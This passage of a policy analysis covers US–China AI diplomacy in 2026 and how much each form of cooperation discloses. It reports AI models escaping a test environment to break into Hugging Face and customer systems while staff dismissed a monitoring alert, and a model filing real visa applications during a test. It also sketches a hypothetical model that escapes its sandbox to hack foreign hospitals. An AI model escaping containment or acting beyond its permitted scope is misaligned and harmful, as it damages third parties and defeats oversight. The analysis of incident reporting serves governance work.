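This also makes notification attractive to governments that trust each other very little. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

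### What the two governments agreed in September

After Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The wording of their statements is almost identical, but the White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and China's State Council to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

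"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, including the systems people use today. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its own announcement. Others in the field use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a reader of the American text might think the AI safety channel covered only systems that do not yet exist.

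The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research organisation, saw this emphasis on routine contact between officials as an attempt to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related argument for talking regularly, and notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

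The channel is still largely undefined. In mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. But until the governments agree on what "serious" means, each can decide for itself, and each has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing incident minor.

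A government also has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other country. OpenAI did not know for days that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have told officials in Washington during that time. For the channel to work, developers in each country would need a fast way to report incidents to their own government, which is probably harder to build than a telephone line between capitals.

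### Trump's reluctance

Within a week of the announcement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). He had already said at the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

One possible explanation is that the channel does not restrict what American companies may build, so Trump can approve of it and still refuse anything that might slow them down. But his statements make it hard for Chinese officials to know how much authority Bessent has. If an American negotiator offers a deeper exchange, the president may disown it the following week.

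The two governments nevertheless kept talking, and by 23 October they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible announcement for their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from that meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives his main points, including the alert channel and the sharing of testing methods. A ChinaTechNews.com report of the same title (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

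The exchange on testing comes closer to what companies keep secret than anything else the two governments have discussed in public. A general account of how to organise a test would reveal little, and much of it is already public. The tests themselves are more sensitive, because some of their techniques can also improve models. CAISI could describe the procedures it designed itself without asking any company, but it would need to ask the developer before explaining how a particular American model behaved under them, because it learned that through agreements with the developer.

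### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a specific definition.

Bessent gave the clearest account of a guardrail the next day, in a television interview. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

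The promise is much broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less clear. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions. The first wording would bar a drone from selecting a target without a person's involvement, while the second might allow it if the operation as a whole had a human commander. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a hundred machine-generated targets in an hour is involved in each decision.

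Neither government would have to reveal anything to make this promise, but it would be hard to check. Although only a few people can order a nuclear launch, armed forces can use AI for planning, intelligence and targeting at every level. To find out whether a person really made the decisions, an inspector would have to examine military software that no government is likely to show a rival.

Trump and Xi did not settle their wider differences in Shenzhen. Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

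Chips remained the largest dispute. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier, is still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply.

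Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting between Trump and Xi that left trade and technology disputes unresolved. Analysts thought the new controls would test the fragile truce between the United States and China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

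### China's offer of access and development

The Chinese government presents cooperation mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi announced in October 2023, argues that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that stop other countries from doing so. This was plainly a complaint about American export controls, but also a promise to countries without a frontier developer of their own.

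China has since created an institution based on that promise. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. None of them is a major Western democracy. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai.

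China's economic planning agency issued two documents at the same conference. One is a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries. The other is an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. The documents would help a government that wants to use AI in its hospitals or farms, but they do not seem to offer what it would need to train a frontier model, above all a very large number of chips.

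Many governments want this kind of help. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Western AI companies that call for international cooperation usually mean cooperation on safety, so they and the governments of poorer countries can easily both support "cooperation" while wanting different things.

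The gap between countries is large. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel also argued that countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it. This is as much a problem for the Chinese offer as for the American one. A country that uses a Chinese model gets a useful tool but has little say in the next version.

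China also runs projects on testing. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating AI models and asked organisations around the world to pool their methods and benchmarks. Sharing a benchmark does not expose a company's model, but it can make the test results unreliable, because developers can train their models on the questions.

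### The dispute over chips and safety

Looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests during his September visit to Washington. He was asking for goods rather than secrets, but chips could be more useful than another company's notes to a laboratory that already understands a training method and lacks only the hardware to use it at full scale.

Chinese officials have reason to see American policy as inconsistent, because the United States asks China to cooperate on safety while trying to slow its industry down. Bessent sees no contradiction. He argued after Shenzhen that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and two rivals can indeed both benefit from avoiding an accidental war. His argument is less convincing for a shared limit on AI development, since the country with fewer chips might fear that a limit would keep it permanently behind.

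Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, raised a similar objection at the Security Council on 23 September, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

Pakistan took the dangers seriously, and its foreign minister told the council that keeping people in control of AI mattered most. The warning is also reasonable, because some American proposals, including Amodei's coalition of democracies, would combine safety rules with a refusal to sell chips to adversaries. A government outside such a coalition cannot easily tell which part of the policy is meant to prevent accidents and which is meant to keep it behind.

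Beside Trump at the White House the next day, Xi similarly said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Hours earlier, Trump had claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". Xi's statement makes that claim hard to believe, though it does not show that China would accept intrusive checks on its laboratories.

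### The UN Secretary-General's call

At the Global Dialogue in July, which was open to all 193 UN member states, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI, which would be much broader than a channel between two countries. He warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a play on the term for having AI write software without reading the code. He also asked for guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons.

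On 23 November Guterres added a one-year deadline, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

"Independent oversight" could require more disclosure than anything the American and Chinese governments have agreed to. An overseer could rely on what governments choose to report, but to check those reports it would need some way to examine models, test results or company records. Governments would have to negotiate the overseer's powers before any company could know which secrets it might have to disclose.

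The timetable looks unrealistic. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the work. The UN dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States, which has most of the computing power, has rejected global control of AI. It took part only at working level in the July dialogue, where White House adviser Katie Strickland stressed adoption and economic growth.

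The UN's scientific panel could still be useful without a treaty. Its 40 members come from every region, and its co-chairs, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the first report to keep the evidence separate from politics. Rival governments can use the same findings without conceding anything to each other. However, the panel can assess only the evidence it has access to, and AI companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models.

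### The Paris Call

A smaller group of six countries and ten companies signed a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

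The promise of outside testing is more concrete than most of what governments have asked for, because a company would have to let outsiders use its model. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide that a particular model or tester is unsuitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let government institutes test their models for years, so the promise may change little for them.

Who signed matters more than the wording. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. An alert system without those two governments could still help a country such as Canada learn of a danger sooner. But it could not stop either the US or China from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is the main purpose of the US–China channel.

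### What each version would have a government hand over

The proposals differ in what passes from one party to another, and in who receives it:

| Form of cooperation | What a party would hand over | Who would receive it | Could it expose a company's secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Warning of a serious incident | The other government | Yes, if the warning describes an unreleased model |
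| US–China exchange on testing | Methods of testing models before release | The other government | Yes, if the methods also improve models |
| Human control of military decisions | A promise | The other government | No |
| Pax Silica | Customs and port records | Partner governments | Not about models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Access to AI, and help with using it | Member countries | Probably not |
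| China's request on chips | Permission to buy better hardware | Chinese buyers | No |
| Paris Call | Incident alerts, and access for outside testers | Other signatories and the testers | Yes, to a limited extent |
| Guterres's framework | Whatever the overseers need | An independent body | Depends on the negotiations |

None of these would have a government give model weights or training methods to a rival. One reason is that Western governments mostly don't have them. Companies own them, and even the American arrangement for government access to models before release is voluntary. If officials shared what they learned through it, developers could stop taking part, and the government would lose its early access to the most capable models.

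The Chinese government may have more power to make its companies disclose their methods, but it has little reason to share those methods with the United States. It gains more from appearing generous to countries that are not competitors.

Governments also have more control over hardware than over knowledge. The United States can license one chip, refuse the next and restrict rented computing power, as it did just before the Shenzhen meeting, but it could not take back a training method once Chinese engineers had learned it. So if Washington wants to offer Beijing something substantial in return for cooperation on safety, it is more likely to offer chips than secrets.

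## What would each kind of cooperation require the parties to reveal?

Two governments can sign a statement of principles without revealing any confidential information, but running an AI laboratory together would require their researchers to share almost everything they know. The table lists eight forms of cooperation in rough order of how much they disclose. The last column shows what a party could withhold without defeating the purpose.

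| Form of cooperation | What a party must reveal | Who learns it | What it can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Its position | Everyone | Everything else |
| Incident notification | That an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and who may be affected | The other government | The technical cause |
| Common test methods | What it tests for, and how | Other testers | Results, and the most dangerous test tasks |
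| Exchange of test results | What particular models can do | Other testers | How the developer made them |
| Shared safety techniques | How it makes a model behave, or contains it | Other developers | Training data, and anything the technique does not need |
| Outside access to a model | How the model responds to whatever the outsider tries | The outside tester | Weights and training methods |
| Transfer of weights | The model itself | The recipient, and anyone who steals it from the recipient | Training data and methods |
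| Joint laboratory | What its researchers know about making models | The partner's researchers, and in practice its government | Very little |

This order is only rough, because the amount of detail shared can matter more than the kind of cooperation. A full technical report on an accident may reveal more than a general talk about safety techniques. It also matters who receives the information. An outside tester may learn a great deal about a model without competitors learning any of it, as long as the tester keeps it confidential.

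A statement of principles doesn't require either side to disclose anything if both would follow the principles anyway. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes this point about Biden and Xi's statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's policy depended on the other's, so officials had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. But each side would probably keep a promise to slow AI development only if the other did, and would want evidence that the other was keeping it.

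### Four risks and four areas of research

A country can lose more than secrets by cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks for a state that works with a rival on technical AI safety:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. A country might regret this because it wanted those abilities for itself, or because it thought them dangerous in anyone's hands.
- The work could help the rival catch up, which mainly worries the country in the lead.
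- It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies, such as the layout of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two countries write together.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use for safety work, and evaluations are methods of testing what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The authors rate each area against each risk:

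| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

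Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all the parties already know. No party needs access to another's systems, and the parties can leave out any subject that is too sensitive. The remaining danger is political, because states and companies sometimes push for standards that favour their own products. The paper gives the example of China, which has held foreign companies to telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had largely pushed through an international body, but it considers such abuse exceptional.

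Verification requires the parties to reveal nearly as little, because it checks a claim they have chosen in advance. For example, a developer might state that it trained a model on a particular dataset, and a verification tool would confirm or refute that. An open-ended investigation into what an unknown dataset contained could reveal much more. The paper compares verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

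Verification is not rated minimal throughout, for two reasons. Engineers who design checks to build into chips may need to know a lot about those chips. A rival that helps write a verification tool could also plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the second danger by developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also see an advantage in joint development, since a country is more likely to trust a tool its own engineers helped build.

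Sharing infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. A computer cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although partners who share the cluster would have a better chance of noticing. The risk of cooperating on evaluations depends heavily on what they test. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon draw on secret knowledge, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it. Tests for bias or false statements have neither problem. Rivals could help each other with these tests, because testing a model in many languages takes people who know those languages and cultures.

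These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they cover only areas where cooperation was already under way or had prominent supporters. The lack of a "high" rating is therefore not evidence about the risks of sharing weights or training models together. The ratings also deliberately exclude benefits. A country that considered only the risks would keep writing standards without ever checking whether anyone followed them.

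The good rating for verification also applies mainly to research on verification tools. Two rivals could develop a tool together quite safely and still refuse to let each other use it, because an inspector in a working data centre may see information unrelated to the claim being checked.

### One accident, three warnings

Bucknall and colleagues count definitions of an "AI incident" and rules for reporting one as protocols, so rivals can write them fairly safely. An actual notification is riskier because it describes something that somebody's model really did. Suppose an American company is testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The model escapes from its test environment and breaks into computers in China. Washington could send Beijing this:

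> On 3 March an AI model under test at an American company left its test environment and entered computer systems in your country. Nobody instructed it to do so. The company has shut it down. We will send more information within 24 hours.

The notice reveals that an American company failed to contain a model, and that the model can break into foreign systems. Since few companies make such models, Chinese officials could probably guess which one it was. The notice would mainly help them avoid mistaking the intrusion for an American attack. They could do little to protect their networks without knowing where to look. They would also have to take Washington's word that nobody ordered the break-in, and a government that had ordered one could send the same notice as cover.

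A message like this needs to arrive quickly at any hour. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a possible model: the centres through which Washington and Moscow maintain a 24-hour communication link to reduce nuclear risks.

A second version could help the people defending the networks:

> Between 02:00 and 09:00 the model connected from the addresses listed below. It used a previously unknown flaw in a file-sharing program to enter the systems of a university and two hospitals, where it copied passwords. Please search your records for these addresses, change the passwords and install the attached patch.

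With these details, Chinese engineers could find and stop the intrusion and check whether other organisations had the same problem. The details would also make Washington's explanation easier to believe, because Chinese investigators could compare them with their own records.

But the notice now amounts to a test result, because it reveals that an unreleased model found an unknown flaw and used it against three organisations within seven hours. A Chinese developer could take that as a target. Until everyone has installed the repair, anyone who has read the notice can also use the flaw against others, including Americans. Washington might therefore want to wait for the repair before describing the flaw, which would delay the warning.

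The third version explains the cause:

> The company was training the model on a simulated network and rewarded it for each machine it captured. The simulation shared a server with the company's own systems, and staff had dismissed an alarm two days earlier. We attach the task, the program that calculates the reward, the settings of the test environment and a full record of the model's reasoning and commands.

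Any developer that received this could check its own test environments for the same mistake, which would improve safety. It could also use the task and the reward program to train its own hacking model. The record of the model's reasoning would help with distillation because it shows step by step how a stronger model solved the problem. And if the company had not yet separated the server from its other systems, an intruder would know where to start looking for the weights.

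Washington can prevent a misunderstanding while leaving out nearly everything in the third version. If it also wants China to repair the damage, it has to send most of the second version. It needs to share the full cause only if it wants to help other developers avoid the same accident.

### How OpenAI disclosed its own accident

OpenAI's public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in became more detailed in much the same way. The first, published on 21 July 2026, included a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then disclosed that its models had reached more outside organisations than it first thought. Thailand's computer emergency team relayed this to Thai readers on 31 July in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026). The team reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol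 and an unreleased experimental model, and that the models had also entered customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies. A foreign security team can use these details to decide whom to warn.

OpenAI and two independent research firms published the technical reports on 26 August. The reports revealed that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

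A competitor could not build a better model from that fact, but a regulator or someone suing the company could use it. Companies therefore have reasons to resist full reports even when their trade secrets are safe. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

Five weeks passed between OpenAI's first account and its technical report. A rule requiring the first notice to explain the full cause would therefore produce very late warnings or guesses. It would be more practical for a developer to tell its own government everything as it learns it. The government could then send a rival the bare facts at once and add whatever the rival needed to protect itself.

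The United States has begun to build the domestic half of such a system. In October, Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It asked a senior defence official to design the process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies may trust defence officials to keep their secrets, but those officials will probably be slow to approve sharing details with China.

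A standard form could make that decision easier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports replace narrative with set categories, each broad enough to contain many incidents, so that readers learn what kind of incident happened but can't identify who was involved. The paper acknowledges that a rare combination of categories can still identify someone. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where "unreleased model" and "attack on a foreign network" might together describe only one company's accident that year.

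Near misses are easier to share because the reports are not urgent. A developer could repair a fault before describing it, which would make the description much less useful to an attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers and governments exchange near misses, vulnerabilities and defensive lessons, perhaps through a dedicated centre like those in other high-risk industries.

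### Test methods and test results

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Deciding what is sensitive is difficult. Thurnherr offers a way for the American and British AI safety institutes to decide, but she wrote it for sharing with an international network of institutes that does not include China.

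Thurnherr sorts information by asking whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security, and whether the information includes anything that may belong to a company. If both answers are no, she calls it a "No Brainer", which the institutes should share by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which they should keep out of the network for now but might share with one close ally. If the answers are less clear, it falls into a "Gray Area", and they should decide case by case.

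The default group includes standards for testing and for managing risk, software for running tests, and lessons on setting up an institute. The grey area includes detailed test methods, early research findings and forecasts of what future models will do. The high-trust group includes access to unreleased models, model weights, private datasets and a developer's knowledge of how it builds its models.

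Common test methods therefore fall into two of her groups. Institutes can freely agree that everyone should test models for hacking ability and how they should report the scores. They need to be more careful about sharing the actual hacking tasks and the tricks for getting a model to attempt them. But if they withhold these and each country uses its own tasks, a "high" score in one country may mean something different in another.

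Thurnherr thinks sharing is worthwhile despite the risks. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and a developer gains less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing also helps institutes avoid repeating each other's work. But she thinks several institutes should still check some results, because they could all miss the same danger if they relied on one test.

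On test results, she worries most that companies may stop confiding in an institute that shares too much. Suppose a developer lets CAISI test a model two months before release, and CAISI sends the results to ten foreign institutes. If one institute leaks them, competitors learn what is coming. The developer has no legal duty to offer its next model so early, so it may wait, or it may answer only the questions CAISI asks, and CAISI might not know what else to ask. CAISI would then have less information to protect Americans with and less to share abroad. The company might also become less willing to help write standards.

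Thurnherr accepts that this danger would shrink if governments could compel companies to share information. Even then, officials would depend on companies to volunteer whatever the officials had not thought to ask about.

Her recommendations would need to be stricter for China. An American institute would probably move most of the grey area into the high-trust group, because a leak to a competing state is the outcome she wants to avoid. The default group would change less, since a country gives away little by sharing what is already public, such as the British institute's test software, Inspect.

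### Safety techniques and access to models

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to go further and exchange techniques for reducing risks, including ways to make models do what users intend, keep them inside a safe environment and protect them from attack. Each side would describe what it does and regularly update the other without demanding anything in return, and the governments would not bargain over the exchange.

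That arrangement makes secrets easier to protect, because each country can stop sharing whenever it likes, but it also lets a country listen carefully and say little. MacCarthy and Schonander would start by discussing hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the areas where Bucknall and colleagues think joint testing is most likely to reveal sensitive knowledge. Rivals have the strongest common interest in these subjects but can say the least about them, so the exchange could easily turn into a series of general presentations.

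Techniques for monitoring and containing a model are probably the best ones to share first. A developer that learns how a competitor isolates its test environments can make its own safer without making its models more capable. Methods that change the model during training are harder to share because, as with RLHF, the details may also help the recipient build a better product.

Outside access to a model can reveal abilities that the developer never mentioned or never noticed, because a tester can try thousands of tasks. The developer can still keep its weights and training methods to itself, as in the tests of o1. But limiting the tester to a few easy tasks would make the test pointless.

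The tester also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure evaluation environments, which keep the test data private while the test runs. Such an environment, if it also protected the weights, could let two parties test a model without handing over either the model or the questions. A competitor could still collect the model's answers for distillation, so the developer would want to limit how many the competitor received.

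American companies are not offering Chinese testers even this much. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, but none was Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese institutions might have a good defensive use for such access, but they would keep the issue off the agenda because an industry analyst they quote calls it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

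A developer that transfers a model's weights permanently loses control of the model. Few calls for cooperation include such a transfer, because a tester can learn most of what it needs by using the model on the developer's computers. Transferring weights becomes important when the aim is for two countries to have equally powerful AI.

### The case for a joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the United States and China should share their best AI completely. They fear that whichever country wins the race could gain permanent military dominance, which would give the country falling behind a reason to attack before that happened. They also think neither country would give up advanced AI the way the United States and Russia agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, because AI would bring great civilian benefits as well as military ones.

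Goldstein and Salib base their solution on the fact that AI models, unlike missiles, are files that cost almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its best model to the other, the gap between them would disappear at once, and the leader would still have the model. But they point out that if the countries simply agreed to swap models, one could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. The recipient would have the model's weights but no way of knowing whether it was the other country's best.

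They therefore propose merging the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the new laboratory to make it the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies of its model.

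Goldstein and Salib write that leaks would be "a feature" in the joint laboratory, because both countries want to advance together and both could use each new idea. A company, by contrast, suffers when its engineers share ideas with a competitor's engineers at a party. They also expect the laboratory to take more care over safety, because neither country would fear falling behind if it slowed down to check a model.

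This answer works only inside the laboratory. Each government would still have other AI companies, and nothing in the proposal stops it from using what its researchers learned in the laboratory to secretly build something better at home. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory to stay ahead of everyone else, and to be sure that it had, each country would need to know what the other was doing elsewhere. This is the same problem that made the simple swap unworkable, except that a cheater would now also start with its rival's best methods.

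Security would be another difficulty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint AI project for the United States and its allies only, and even that would need very strict protection. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would control the buildings, networks and staff vetting. The paper warns that this would probably make hiring and research much harder. A laboratory shared with China could hardly put one country's security agencies in charge of the other's researchers. If its security were weak, criminals or other states might steal its models, but if security were strict, it might lose its best people and then the lead that the proposal depends on.

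International projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion reactor that brings rival powers together, is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. A one-year delay would probably make a joint AI laboratory irrelevant, because both governments would turn back to their own companies.

The United States would find the equal division of computing power hard to accept, since it has far more than China and restricts Chinese access to chips to preserve that lead. A country that expects to win the AI race would be giving up the advantages it expects to gain. Goldstein and Salib reply that it would only be "giving up a shot at ruling the world". This should persuade a government that fears losing more than it hopes to win, but senior American officials currently talk as if they intend to win.

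A much smaller joint project could avoid some of these problems. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, which countries would build and maintain together. The partners would contribute money and hardware, and each could keep its frontier models and training methods private. They could also test verification tools on the cluster, which would hold nobody's trade secrets.

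## How much already passes between rivals without an agreement?

Rival AI developers already learn a great deal from one another without agreeing to cooperate. Some publish their models' weights. Others train on the outputs of a competitor's models, hire its engineers or, occasionally, steal its files. Competitors can gain a released model's abilities in these ways within months, but they learn how to make the next one more slowly.

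### What the downloader of an open-weight model gets

The most capable open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the day it went on sale in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline. Only its customers could use the model for the first twelve days or so, but anyone with enough hardware has been able to run it since.

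The hardware needed to run the model is a serious obstacle for most people. The model's 2.8 trillion numbers fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site ITHome, pointed out that a single consumer graphics card has almost no chance of running it. A rival laboratory already owns suitable machines, so it can run the model in private, examine it and train it further.

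The rival also learns how Moonshot arranged the model, because nobody can run the weights without knowing that. For example, Moonshot replaced some of the layers that relate each word in a text to every other word with a kind that lets the model handle long documents with less computation. The rival can copy that idea into its own models.

Moonshot keeps its training data and methods to itself. It built K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that a program or another model grades) across hundreds of kinds of work. The weights contain the result of that practice but not the tasks or the grading programs. Moonshot announced the model in a launch post that mostly listed test scores, rather than in a technical report (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company said it had reworked its training software so that extra computing power brought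 steady improvement, which any competitor would like to know how to do.

The post gave more detail about safety. It explained how Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the weights. A developer has a particular reason to do this with an open-weight model, since it can't withdraw the model later if criminals misuse it.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

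DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his company's policy in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead in a fast-moving field, and that a company's lasting protection is its team and what the team has learned. On this view, a model's weights are not worth guarding for long because a better model will soon replace it.

Chinese laboratories also have commercial reasons to release their models. A European bank that would never send its documents to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own computers. Developers who build products on a free model may later pay its maker for faster service. Other companies' data centres can also serve users that a Chinese laboratory lacks the advanced chips to serve itself. Moonshot gives up less revenue than it might seem, because few customers can run a model of this size.

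The Chinese government presents open-source AI as generosity. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Xi urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai where he launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. The message was well timed, coming a few weeks after the American export controls on two Anthropic models. The day before Xi spoke, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had instructed American diplomats to push back against talk of a US "kill switch", which no government can have over a model that a user has already downloaded.

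Xi's offer is real, but it covers less than the word "open-source" suggests. Hajdari compares an open model to a recipe published in full. That fits a model whose maker also publishes the data and the training code. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the finished model and has to work out how it was made.

### The American dispute over open models

In the United States, open release divides the industry. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Amodei argues that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access, improve the safeguards or stop misuse. OpenAI, which has published an open-weight model, was less hostile. Its spokesperson said progress by Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national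 framework, but did not explain how one would work.

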